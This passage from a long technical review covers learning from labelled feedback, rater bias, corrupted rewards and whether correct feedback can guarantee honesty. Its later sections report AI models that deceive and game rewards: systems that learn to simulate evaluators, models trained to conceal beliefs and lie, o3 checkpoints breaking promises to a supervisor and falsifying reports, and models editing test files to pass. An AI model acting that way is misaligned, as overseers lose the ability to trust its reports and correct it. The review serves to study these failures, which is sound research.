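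A fixed budget can still save time when the list of candidates is finite. Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit*, ask how many different examples a generator needs before it is guaranteed to produce a new true statement at every later step, whichever candidate is correct and whatever order the examples come in. The number depends on how much the remaining candidates have in common. If they agree on only 500 statements, and all 500 have already appeared as examples, the generator has no new statement left that is certain to be true.

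A query about a statement on which two candidates disagree always eliminates at least one of them. For one class of simple text patterns, Butoi and Cotterell prove that the number of examples needed is at most

a^((c − f)(s − 1) + 1),

where a is the size of the alphabet, c the number of candidates, f the number of queries and s a measure of how complicated each pattern is. With a two-letter alphabet, ten candidates and s = 5, the bound is about 2.2 trillion examples without queries and about 2.1 million with five. If some question always splits the remaining candidates in half, progress is faster still, and ten questions are enough to pick out one candidate in a thousand.

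Such questions do not always exist. One of their examples has ten symbols and ten candidates. Candidate 1 allows symbol 1 any number of times and requires every other symbol exactly once, candidate 2 does the same for symbol 2, and so on. Any two candidates share only the 3,628,800 strings in which each symbol appears exactly once. In the worst case each query eliminates one candidate, so two remain after eight queries, and the generator can still run out of safe strings after 3,628,800 examples. A ninth query would identify the correct candidate without any examples.

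For context-free languages, a class of patterns that includes nested brackets, some number of examples is always enough, but no algorithm can compute that number from the candidates, with or without queries. Butoi and Cotterell regard this as their most consequential result because it means nobody can know in advance how many examples they will need.

A generator may need many examples before it makes its last mistake and still make few mistakes in total. According to *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026), a generator with a finite list of candidates can limit its total mistakes to the base-2 logarithm of the list's length. With ten candidates, it would make at most three mistakes.

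### Whether the theorem supports RLHF

Karbasi and colleagues say their theorem gives RLHF theoretical support and helps explain why it has proved indispensable. They call negative examples "fundamentally necessary" for detecting errors. As practical evidence, they cite a 2023 detector by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, who trained it on sentences labeled correct or incorrect and found that it clearly outperformed methods based on the probabilities a model assigns to its own words.

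The theorems show that correct examples alone are usually not enough to detect errors, but that adding a label for every statement makes detection possible. Detection can also be possible without these labels if the list of candidate truths is shorter.

RLHF also mostly collects comparisons rather than error labels. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes replacing numerical labels with comparisons as central to RLHF, and *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) gives the usual reason: people find it easier to compare answers than to score them. A comparison alone does not reveal whether either answer is incorrect. But if a rater always prefers correct answers to incorrect ones, any answer that loses to a known incorrect answer must also be incorrect. Few comparisons include a known incorrect answer, so the theorem is a better argument for asking experts to mark errors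 than for RLHF as developers usually practise it.

In practice, experts also label only a finite number of outputs, and they make mistakes. With finitely many labels, the guarantee no longer holds, as the argument about limited queries shows, although sampling can still find common errors. If an expert marks even one true output as incorrect, the lookup detector reports an error forever. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) finds that wrong labels hamper trained detectors too.

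Finally, the theorem is about testing a fixed system, and RLHF changes the system. Detecting one false output does not show how to train a model that avoids the others. In the theory, labels matter less for producing true statements than the word "indispensable" suggests, because Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator succeeds without them. Labels add breadth, since an algorithm with unlimited queries identifies the truth and can then produce every true statement and no false ones.

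Some experimental evidence suggests that a detector trained on labels can improve a generator. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* uses its classifier to guide DPO training of a language model with half a billion parameters. The share of 4,500 test answers containing hallucinations, or made-up claims, fell from 85.5% to 37.7%. However, the classifier itself appears to have produced those rates, so part of the drop may come from false answers that it fails to detect.

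## When the labels themselves are wrong

The guarantees for labelled data assume that every label is correct, but raters make mistakes. Random mistakes average out over many labels, and a bias unique to one rater shows up as disagreement with the others. But if all raters share a bias, their labels look exactly like those of unbiased raters with different values, so collecting more labels from the same people does not help tell the two apart.

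### Where rating errors come from

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, split the error in a label into three parts:

error = difficulty of the item + the rater's stable tendencies + situational noise.

In one example, a rater without medical expertise twice rejects the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures. In another, a rater correctly accepts that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, then rejects the claim when asked again, perhaps because they are tired or distracted. An ambiguous item can mislead even careful and skilled raters, and they may well make the same mistake.

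The same cause can produce different patterns of error. Raters who get tired at different times make scattered mistakes, but if a whole team judges the hardest prompts at the end of a shift, their mistakes may all go the same way. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers this possibility for RLHF, including changes in state that bias many raters at once.

### Random mistakes

The simplest model flips each label with the same probability η, independently of the item and of all other labels. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains why a learner can cope with this. A rule that is wrong on a fraction e of items disagrees with a fraction

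η + (1 − 2η)e

of the noisy labels. With η = 20%, a rule that is wrong on 10% of items disagrees with 26% of the labels, and a rule that is wrong on 20% of items disagrees with 32%. The noise narrows the gap from 10 points to 6, so the learner needs more labels to see it, but the better rule still fits better. At η = 50% the gap disappears, and above that the worse rule fits better.

The ranking of rules can also change if some items have noisier labels than others. Suppose 40% of labels are wrong on difficult items and none on easy ones. A rule that errs on 10% of all items, all of them easy, disagrees with the labels 10 points more often than a perfect rule does. A rule that errs on 15% of all items, all of them difficult, disagrees only 15 × 0.2 = 3 points more often, so it looks better even though it makes more mistakes. The perfect rule still fits best as long as the noise rate stays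 below half on every item, a condition called Massart noise. A learner with unlimited data will therefore find the perfect rule if it is among the candidates.

Random flips in comparison labels preserve the order of each pair but distort the size of the reward gaps. Under the Bradley–Terry model with T = 1, flipping 20% of choices lowers the preference rate for a reward gap of 1 from 73% to 64%, and for a gap of 3 from 95% to 77%. A learner that ignores the flips infers gaps of 0.57 and 1.22, so the larger gap seems about twice the smaller one instead of three times. This can change what a system chooses when it trades off reward on one prompt against reward on another. A learner that knows the flip rate η can correct the distortion.

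*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on partly randomised labels, tested them on clean ones, and found that random errors did limited damage. On one benchmark, average accuracy was 80% with a quarter of the labels randomised, 76% with half and 72% with three quarters. With all labels randomised, it was 53%, close to chance.

Flipped labels are harder to correct when the chance of a flip depends on the item. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) fits a model of these flips alongside the policy, and proves that the flip model converges quickly if the reward model or policy already predicts the true preferences accurately. This result leaves open how to learn such a reward model or policy from flipped labels.

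### How disagreement exposes one rater's bias

In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers that might contain errors. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes their model as a workhorse for combining labels from many people. The model gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of how likely the rater is to give each label for each true answer. A lenient rater might accept 95% of correct answers but also 40% of incorrect ones. The learner has to infer both the true answers and these tables from the pattern of agreement among raters.

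A simple case shows how this is possible. Suppose three raters judge the same answers, and each is equally accurate on correct and incorrect ones. Let e = 2a − 1, where a is a rater's accuracy, so that e is 0 for a rater who guesses and 1 for a perfect one. If raters i and j err independently, then

2 × P(i and j agree) − 1 = eᵢeⱼ.

Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, raters 1 and 3 agree 66% of the time, and raters 2 and 3 agree 62% of the time. The products e₁e₂, e₁e₃ and e₂e₃ are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. So e₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, which gives e₁ = 0.8 and means the first rater is right 90% of the time. The same calculation, which doesn't require checking any answers, gives 80% for the second rater and 70% for the third.

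*Blind Multiclass Ensemble Classification* (2017) states the two assumptions behind such results: most raters do better than chance, and the raters' errors are independent given the true answer. Without the first, the agreement rates in the example would fit accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% equally well. Dawid and Skene did not establish when the data determine their model, but later researchers proved that the data do under suitable conditions.

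The method can go badly wrong when raters' errors are not independent. Three raters who rely on the same mistaken textbook agree 100% of the time, so the formula gives each an accuracy of 100%. Milder cases occur in practice. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that a panel of nine AI judges carried about as much information as two independent votes. On MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the Dawid–Skene method was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote, although the method helped on another dataset.

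*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) drops the independence assumption and proves that, without it, the judges' reports place no limit on the share of items that are true. Every pattern of reports could be equally common among true and false items, in which case the reports would carry no information about the truth. Assuming that judges are at least as likely to accept true items as false ones doesn't help, because the two rates could still be equal.

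### When every rater adds the same amount for length

In the earlier example with T = 1, a bonus of 0.5 for length explained why raters picked the longer of two equally accurate answers 62% of the time. If all raters add this bonus by mistake to a true reward r, they choose each answer with the same probability as unbiased raters whose true reward is r′ = r + 0.5L, where L is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. The learner cannot tell the two cases apart even if it knows everything else about the choice rule, and the better answer may be different in each case.

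| | Raters are biased towards length | Raters value length |
|---|---|---|
| True reward of the short answer | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| True reward of the long answer | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bias towards the long answer | 0.5 | 0 |
| Chance that a rater picks the long answer | 55% | 55% |
| Better answer | Short | Long |

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) works out what a learner can infer from votes when raters differ in how much they favour an attribute such as length. Each rater k adds a bias θₖ to the reward of every answer with the attribute. Even with unlimited votes, the learner can't determine the average bias. It can determine the difference between any two raters' biases if it knows who cast each vote and if a chain of shared comparisons between answers with and without the attribute links all the raters.

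For example, three raters might have biases of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 when length is worth nothing. If length is instead worth 0.5, biases of −0.3, 0 and 0.3 produce the same votes. The votes therefore show that the third rater favours length by 0.6 more than the first, but not whether the third overvalues it or the first undervalues it.

Training can greatly amplify a modest bias that raters share. In DPO, a reward bonus of c multiplies the odds of giving an answer with the attribute, relative to the same answer without it, by exp(c/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. A bonus of c = 0.5 for length makes raters choose the long answer in 62% of otherwise equal pairs. With λ = 0.1, it multiplies the odds of a long answer by e⁵, or about 148, so the trained model could give long answers nearly every time.

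The BA-DPO method estimates raters' biases and keeps them out of the policy. Because the votes don't determine the average bias, developers have to choose it, either by keeping the attribute as common as it was in the starting model or by setting a target. Ferrara and colleagues tested the method on answers signed with names that signal a gender and an ethnicity, using 60 simulated raters with known biases. Ordinary DPO raised the probability of the favoured marker from 0.5 to 0.96, and BA-DPO removed 81–95% of that shift. With 227 real raters, BA-DPO removed about half of the length that DPO added to answers, without lowering their judged quality.

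Only the simulated test shows that the method removes bias, because nobody knows how much of the real raters' preference for length was a mistake. Ferrara and colleagues call the choice of average a normative decision that the labels do not determine. *compar:IA* (2026) describes the same difficulty on the French government's public site for comparing chatbots, where the effect of style is hard to separate from users' genuine preferences.

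### Shared errors that agreement hides

Disagreement between judges, which developers often treat as a warning sign, cannot measure an error that all the judges make. *Wrong Together* (2026) examines AI systems that simulate how people in different countries answer questions. It attributes 58% of the variance in the simulators' errors to a component they all share. Adding the same offset to every simulator's answer changes the error but leaves every measure of disagreement unchanged.

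Some shared errors can still be detected from contradictory answers, without expert labels. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, ask pairs of language models to judge statements such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and, separately, its reverse. Exactly one is true, so if two models both accept both statements, they have made an error in common. But if both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, their answers are consistent, and this method can't distinguish them from correct answers.

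In tests of 15 models, as many as 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone were enough to show that at least 11% were. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a higher minimum using only the models' verdicts. Checking for contradictions also finds fewer errors as models become more consistent, whether or not they become more accurate.

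Developers can also cancel a shared bias if they know that some change to the question should make no difference. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the example of a judge that favours whichever answer comes first. Asking the judge twice, with the order swapped, and averaging the two scores removes this bias completely. The method works because everyone accepts that order does not affect an answer's quality. It does not remove a preference for longer answers, however many times the judgement is repeated, because swapping the order does not change which answer is longer.

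### The corrupted-reward theorem

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, prove a general version of this ambiguity for systems that learn by acting. Each state s has a true reward between 0 and 1, but the system observes only

observed reward(s) = Cₛ(true reward(s)),

where the corruption function C can change rewards differently in different states. In their example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading.

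Suppose the sensor reads 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen, and the robot has 100 steps to divide between them. If the sensor is right, each step in the kitchen loses 1 point compared with a step in the shower. If it is reversed in both places, each step in the shower loses 1 point instead. The readings are the same in both cases. A robot that spends 30 steps in the shower loses 70 points in the first case and 30 in the second. Any division loses at least 50 points in one of the cases, and the most a policy can lose is 100.

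The theorem extends this to every environment, provided that all reward functions and all corruption functions are possible. It states that

worst-case regret of any policy ≥ ½ × worst-case regret of the worst policy.

The proof replaces every true reward r with 1 − r and changes the corruption function so that the system observes the same history. The system therefore behaves the same way in both cases, and its true rewards in the two cases add up to a fixed total, so a higher reward in one means a lower reward in the other. Armstrong and Mindermann used this bound in their argument about irrational people.

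The assumption that any corruption is possible is extreme, and Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising because this assumption leaves no connection between observed and true reward. A more informative theorem limits corruption to a few states and assumes that good states are plentiful. Even then, a system that reasons about which rewards are corrupt can do almost as badly as possible, losing 0.99 points per step out of a maximum of 1 when 100 states are at risk. It settles on the state whose observed reward seems most likely to indicate high true reward, and that state may be corrupt.

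A "quantilising" system limits the damage from corrupt rewards, without identifying them, by picking at random among all the states whose observed reward exceeds some threshold. Its average loss is at most about 0.06 per step if no more than 0.1% of states are corrupt, good states are plentiful, and the system can stay in any state it chooses. This bound depends on corruption being rare, so it doesn't cover a bias that affects every long answer.

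The true rewards can be easier to identify when several sources judge the same state. Suppose there are two states and at most one corrupt source. If both sources report rewards of 0 for the first state and 1 for the second, the reports must be right, because otherwise both sources would be corrupt. If each source reports only on its own state, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, three of the four pairs of rewards are still possible.

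Everitt and colleagues prove that a system can learn all the true rewards in finite expected time if every state has reports from either a source known to be safe or more than 2q sources, where q is the maximum number of corrupt sources. With q = 2, five sources are enough, because at least three of them report the true reward and a majority vote finds it. The theorem assumes that uncorrupted sources are exactly right. If five raters all overvalue length, then q is 5, and a majority vote among them produces the same error.

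### How many queries separate two worlds

A standard way to prove limits on learning is to construct two possible worlds and ask how much data a learner needs to tell them apart. Suppose raters are unreliable on a share α of prompts, the hard cases, and each prompt has two possible actions. Action 1 is better on the hard prompts in one world, and action 2 is better in the other. Raters pick action 1 on these prompts with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other. On all other prompts the worlds are the same. If choosing the policy for the wrong world costs γ, the expected loss after n queries on random prompts, averaged over the two worlds, is at least

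(γ/4) × exp(−nακ), where κ = 2ε × log((1 + 2ε)/(1 − 2ε)).

Here κ is the KL divergence between the two worlds' labels on a hard prompt, and it is about 8ε² when ε is small.

Although the bound contains an exponential, the number of queries it requires to reach a given fraction of γ grows only in proportion to 1/(αε²). That number is large when hard cases are rare and the bias is slight. With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, κ is about 0.02 and the exponent reaches 1 at about 5,000 queries. By then the guaranteed loss has fallen from 0.25γ to 0.09γ. The bound allows a loss of 1% of γ after about 16,000 queries, and at 50,000 the guaranteed loss is about 0.00001γ.

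A "calibration oracle" identifies the hard prompts. The learner can then take a majority vote over the labels on those prompts, and 921 labels are enough to reduce the expected loss to 1% of γ. If hard prompts turn up only at random, collecting that many labels takes about 92,000 queries. This number grows in proportion to 1/(αε²), as does the lower bound without an oracle, so comparing the two bounds does not show that the oracle removes a need for exponentially many queries. An oracle that lets the learner choose hard prompts does reduce the number of queries by a factor of 100.

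These calculations assume that the labels differ between the two worlds and that the learner knows which labels belong to which world. The labels may not differ if the direction of the bias is also unknown. Suppose raters pick action 1 on hard prompts 55% of the time. This could be because action 1 is better and raters slightly favor the better action, or because action 2 is better and they slightly favor the worse one. Reversing both the reward and the bias leaves every label probability the same, as in the proof by Everitt and colleagues.

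In that case κ = 0, so the exponent stays at zero for any number of queries. The learner can only guess, and its expected loss averages γ/2 over the two worlds. The calibration oracle doesn't help. With it, the learner can confirm precisely that raters pick action 1 on hard prompts 55% of the time, but it can't tell whether they are right to do so. Knowing where raters are biased is useful only if the learner also knows the direction of the bias or can get better labels there.

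### Audit labels, outcomes and independent raters

Audit labels are judgements from a source the developer has reason to trust, such as an expert who checks each answer carefully. In the two-world example, one correct audit label on any prompt known to be hard is enough to determine which action is better. The calibration oracle identifies hard prompts, so the developer can audit one directly. Without it, the developer needs about 300 random audits for a 95% chance of including at least one hard prompt.

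Audits can also settle the length example, if auditors compare pairs of answers that are equally good apart from length. Auditors who do not value length pick the longer answer 50% of the time, and those who value it at 0.5 pick it 62% of the time. With about 70 comparisons, these rates are two standard errors apart. The developer still needs a reason to treat the auditors' judgement as the standard, and auditors with the same bias as the raters would only repeat it.

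A few trusted labels can correct a large number of biased ones. *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (2026) simulated panels of 20 AI judges that shared the same bias. Its method used 100 or 400 human labels to learn how the judges' scores related to human judgement, including whether the relationship was positive or negative. This worked even when the judges systematically preferred the opposite of what people did.

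How developers choose the items to audit matters. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) picks them by a known random procedure. In its simulations, these random audits kept the confidence intervals valid even when all the AI judges failed together on about 8% of items, though inaccurate judges made the estimates less efficient.

Simple random audits can be wasteful when errors are rare. In a case described in *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), 13% of postings had the feature of interest and the AI labels missed 55% of those. A random audit of 250 postings would contain only about 18 misses, and the precision of the correction would depend on them. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) reduces the number of audits by concentrating on the labels that most affect the final result, but it treats the experts' labels as correct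 and acknowledges that they may be wrong.

Even rough knowledge of how accurate judges are can narrow the possibilities. Suppose judges accept 70% of all items, and audits establish that they accept at least 90% of true items and reject at least 80% of false ones. Chen and colleagues show that the share of true items must then lie between

(0.7 + 0.8 − 1)/0.8 = 62.5% and 0.7/0.9 = 77.8%.

Without the audits it could be anything from 0 to 100%. This calculation doesn't require the judges' errors to be independent.

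When an outcome can be verified, it can replace a trusted rater. A developer can run a program to see whether it works, or check a prediction after the event. The result does not depend on how convincing the answer looked, so a bias that all raters share cannot affect it. But the result covers only what the check measures, so running a program can show that a rater approved broken code but not whether the explanation that came with the code was too long.

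Raters with independent errors can also break the tie. If one rater accepts 10% of false claims, another accepts 5%, and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. If the first rater shares all of the second rater's errors, the figure is 5%. The developer needs some reason to believe the errors are independent, since raters who agree may be right or may share a mistake.

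Choosing judges from different sources is not enough to keep them from accepting the same false claims. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity, then compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families. With one type of classifier, pairing across families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but that rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

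## Why correct feedback can still leave honesty undetermined

Even if every label in training is correct, a system may learn to predict what its evaluators would accept instead of reporting what it believes. The two strategies give the same answers wherever the evaluators are right, so correct labels cannot distinguish between them. They differ on questions that the system can answer but its evaluators cannot check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) poses the problem of training a system to answer such questions honestly. "Latent" means hidden from the person who asks.

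### The diamond and the camera

Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, takes a possible plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show. Another part searches for plans whose predicted video looks good to people. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake may produce the same reassuring video as a plan that stops the thief. But the predictor has to take the swap into account to predict the video, so in some sense it has the information that people lack.

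Developers could add a reporter, a component that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?", and train it only on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. This avoids wrong feedback from raters who see only part of what happened, but two different reporters would still score perfectly. A "direct translator" translates the predictor's internal information about the diamond into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video. After a swap that nobody could detect, the direct translator would answer that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator would answer that it is safe.

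### Honest answers and true answers

Friedl and colleagues study the problem with causal influence diagrams, which represent the system's decisions, its training score and other variables, with arrows showing which affect which. In their main example, an AI weather reporter receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and answers questions about the weather. Its developers see the same measurements. Sunshine has arrows to the measurements because it affects them, but it has no arrow to the score because nobody records it. Developers can check an answer about rainfall against the record, but for sunshine they can only reward the answer they infer from the measurements.

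An answer is truthful if it is correct. It is honest if it gives the value that the system considers most likely. In symbols, answer y to a question about Y is honest if

P(Y = y | observations) ≥ P(Y = y′ | observations) for every other value y′,

where P comes from the system's own model of the world. A football referee who trusts linesmen with a 99% success rate is honest, but not truthful, on the rare occasion when they mislead him.

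Rewarding true answers encourages honesty. A system that thinks there is a 70% chance of sunshine expects to be right 70% of the time if it answers "sunny" and 30% if it answers "not sunny". Friedl and colleagues also prove that for a sufficiently capable system with enough information, the honest answers are exactly the true ones. Correct feedback therefore gives the system an incentive to be honest during training, but it doesn't determine how the system will answer in conditions that training did not cover.

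### The impossibility theorem

The theorem has three premises:

- The evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess, and this guess is right in all training conditions.
- The evaluator's best guess is wrong in some condition outside training.
- Training is indifferent between all systems that earn the highest possible expected score in the training conditions. For all the developers know, it may produce any of them.

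Training may produce an "evaluation simulator", which gives whatever answer the evaluator would consider correct. To prove this, Friedl and colleagues consider a system that gives the evaluator's answer in every possible condition. The evaluator is right throughout training, so this system earns the highest score and is among those that training may produce. But the evaluator is wrong in at least one condition outside training, and there the system repeats the error even though it has the knowledge to answer correctly.

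Suppose the weather reporter's developers assume that hot, dry days are sunny, which is true of every report used in training. They later use the system in a region where wildfire smoke usually hides the sun on such days, and the system has learned this.

| Report | Truth | Evaluator's guess | Honest system | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot and dry, in training | Sunny | Sunny | Sunny | Sunny |
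| Cool and wet, in training | Not sunny | Not sunny | Not sunny | Not sunny |
| Hot and dry, in the smoky region | Not sunny | Sunny | Not sunny | Sunny |

More reports like those in the first two rows would not help, however many the developers collected.

A companion theorem shows that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every system that earns the highest possible expected score is dishonest. A mistake is learnable if the system's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. Suppose a programmer labels code as correct or incorrect and overlooks a certain kind of bug 80% of the time. For code with that bug, "correct" is the answer most likely to earn the reward. If she overlooked the bug only 20% of the time, the honest answer, "incorrect", would be more likely to earn it. The theorem holds for almost all environments in which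 the best answers depend on the conditions and an answer affects nothing except the score.

Together, the theorems imply that if developers leave hard questions out of training, the data fit both an honest system and an evaluation simulator, but if they include hard questions that evaluators systematically get wrong, the data fit the simulator better.

### What the premises assume

The theorem shows that training may produce an evaluation simulator, but not how likely this is. Its standard is certainty, so a method that produced an honest system 999 times in 1,000 would still fail.

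The conclusion follows mostly from the premise of indifference. The formal theorem covers only indifferent strategies, though the paper's abstract does not mention this premise. The paper's definition of indifference already implies that training may produce either system. The proof adds that the evaluation simulator is one of the systems in which correct feedback can reveal no fault.

The starting network, its architecture and the optimisation algorithm all influence which solution training reaches when several score equally well. If developers knew that their procedure always reached the honest solution, the theorem would not apply to it. But they would need a reason other than the score to believe this. Similarly, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that the assumptions needed to infer values from behaviour cannot themselves be inferred from that behaviour.

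The theorem is also limited to feedback on behaviour. Friedl and colleagues represent a system only by the policy it follows in each condition, so two systems with the same policies count as the same system, whatever happens inside them. The theorem does not cover feedback based on a network's internal activity, which they suggest for future work.

The theorem may make the problem easier than it is in practice, because it assumes that the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables. For example, a question about sunshine means the same thing to both. Christiano and colleagues worry most about cases where the predictor uses concepts that have no simple human equivalent.

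### Making more facts checkable

One reply is to extend training to questions that would fool the evaluator but whose answers the developers can find out another way. One such question is enough to distinguish an honest system from a perfect simulator of that evaluator. Facts that are hidden at first can also become observable later. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in Uranus's orbit before Johann Galle observed the planet through a telescope in 1846.

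Christiano and colleagues consider having a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses, and the operator exploits one that an observer doesn't think of. The observer will see nothing wrong, so a reporter that predicts the observer's answer gets the case wrong. But a reporter that simulates an ideally careful person, who checks all 100 weaknesses, gets it right. That reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

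AI assistants might teach people the missing physics, which would rule out this reporter too. The remaining danger is a reporter that simulates people with the best understanding such assistants could give them. It would fail only if the predictor had learned something that even these people did not know. Christiano and colleagues think this is possible because training a network to make predictions may take much less computing power than producing explanations that people can follow.

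The argument concerns the worst case. The theorem requires only that the evaluator be wrong somewhere outside training, which could mean one case in a billion or most of the cases people care about. Each extension of training reduces the number of questions on which an evaluation simulator could mislead anyone. If developers can eventually test every output that matters, the remaining questions may be unimportant.

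### Looking inside the system

If developers can detect a system's beliefs in its internal activity, they might not have to rely on its answers. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four lie detectors for language models. Two used the tested model's internal activity, one used the probabilities that model gave to answers to follow-up questions, and the fourth was a language model that read the tested model's written reasoning. When the researchers used prompts to make 31 models lie, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models.

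They then trained 13 versions of two language models to conceal something. One version acted on the belief that the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate into French a sentence about going to a bakery, it used the feminine form "je suis allée".

The detectors were much less reliable on these models. Cooney and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest answers, which is 0.5 for guessing. For the three detectors that did not read the written reasoning, median balanced accuracy fell from between 0.81 and 0.85 when the original models lied on instruction to between 0.50 and 0.65 on the trained versions. The detector that read the reasoning reached 0.82, but this comparison favoured it because the researchers had used the same kind of reasoning to confirm what the models believed.

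Such tests are partly circular. To test a lie detector, researchers need a model whose beliefs they know, and finding out what it believes is itself a form of lie detection. They can therefore test detectors only on lies that some method can already expose. A detector trained on those lies must generalise to lies that nobody can check, which is close to the original problem. These results show that current detectors are unreliable, but a network's internal activity may still contain the necessary information.

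### Whether training might favour honesty

Christiano and colleagues found it plausible that ordinary training would produce the direct translator, since the predictor has already inferred what happened. They also looked for penalties that would make this more likely.

One idea is to penalise complexity. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, while a direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones. Suppose the model of human reasoning takes 10 million bits. The penalty favours the honest translator if the dictionary takes 1 million bits, but it favours the simulator if the predictor represents the room atom by atom and the dictionary takes 100 million.

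Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about penalising computing time, because the translator can reuse calculations that the predictor has already made. This penalty works only if the training questions make simulating a person slow enough. Another option is to check whether answers are consistent across similar situations. If someone tampers with the camera in two nearly identical cases, obviously in one and invisibly in the other, a human simulator reports tampering only in the obvious case. A dishonest reporter might learn to avoid such inconsistencies, but this could take more computation than answering honestly. Christiano and colleagues found possible counterexamples to every penalty they considered, but did not prove that all penalties fail. Christiano put the chance that a solution exists even for the worst case at about 50%.

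*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes changing the training data, recording most text as claims that someone made, separately from statements about the world. For example, "a forecaster said it was sunny" and "it was sunny" would each have their own probability. The predictor would learn to estimate these probabilities from a fixed dataset, with no reward for the effects of its answers, so training would not select for answers that please people.

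If this worked, training would no longer reward honest reporting and predicting an evaluator equally. However, the paper specifies what separating claims from facts must achieve but gives no algorithm for doing it. The data must also establish what a factual sentence means when nobody can observe the fact. The main theorem of Bengio and colleagues bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, under assumptions about the training process and how rare such predictors are. It does not prove that the predictor will interpret questions about hidden facts as intended. Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to systems of this kind.

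### Experiments with planted beliefs

Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for evidence of which solution training favours in practice. They studied reward-seeking, a model's tendency to act on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the process that scores the model's outputs. In one case from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asked for a random odd number. The prompt also contained stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

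A model that recognises such a prompt as a test may choose whatever it thinks the testers want to see. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore planted beliefs through further training on invented articles, memos and other documents. They made two copies of each model. The documents for one copy described a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers loops. The documents for the other copy reversed these preferences. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The main measure was

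grader gap = rate of comprehensions if the grader rewards them − rate if the grader rewards loops.

A model that wrote comprehensions 90% of the time in the first case and 20% in the second would have a gap of 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. A negative gap would mean that the model followed the leadership's preference more often. The two parties' preferences must conflict because, when the researchers planted only one party's preference in early tests, models inferred that the others wanted the same thing.

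Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints (saved stages) of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that did not include safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Gaps between pairs without the grader changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

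In one test of honesty, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, then complete a coding task that required it. The latest checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty. When the documents swapped these preferences, it broke its promise 9% of the time. For the earliest checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model had to falsify reports to succeed.

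To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measure usually identified the right party, but on three of the four evaluations the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers also tested two models that had learned to edit test files instead of solving the problems when Redwood Research trained them on coding tasks. On one set of short tasks, this training raised the average grader gap from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

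These findings make it harder to assume that reinforcement learning will favour what developers intend, but they do not directly test the theorem about perfect feedback. Redwood's models earned rewards for cheating, so their feedback contained mistakes the models could learn. The feedback in the o3 run may have too, in which case the companion theorem describes that run better. The tests also measured coding style, broken promises and falsified reports rather than answers about facts hidden from evaluators.

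The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run, and the planted documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. The o3 checkpoints can't show whether later safety training would have reduced the gap. However, gpt-oss-120b already had its 33-point gap before Redwood trained it to cheat.

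## From unlimited data to real training runs

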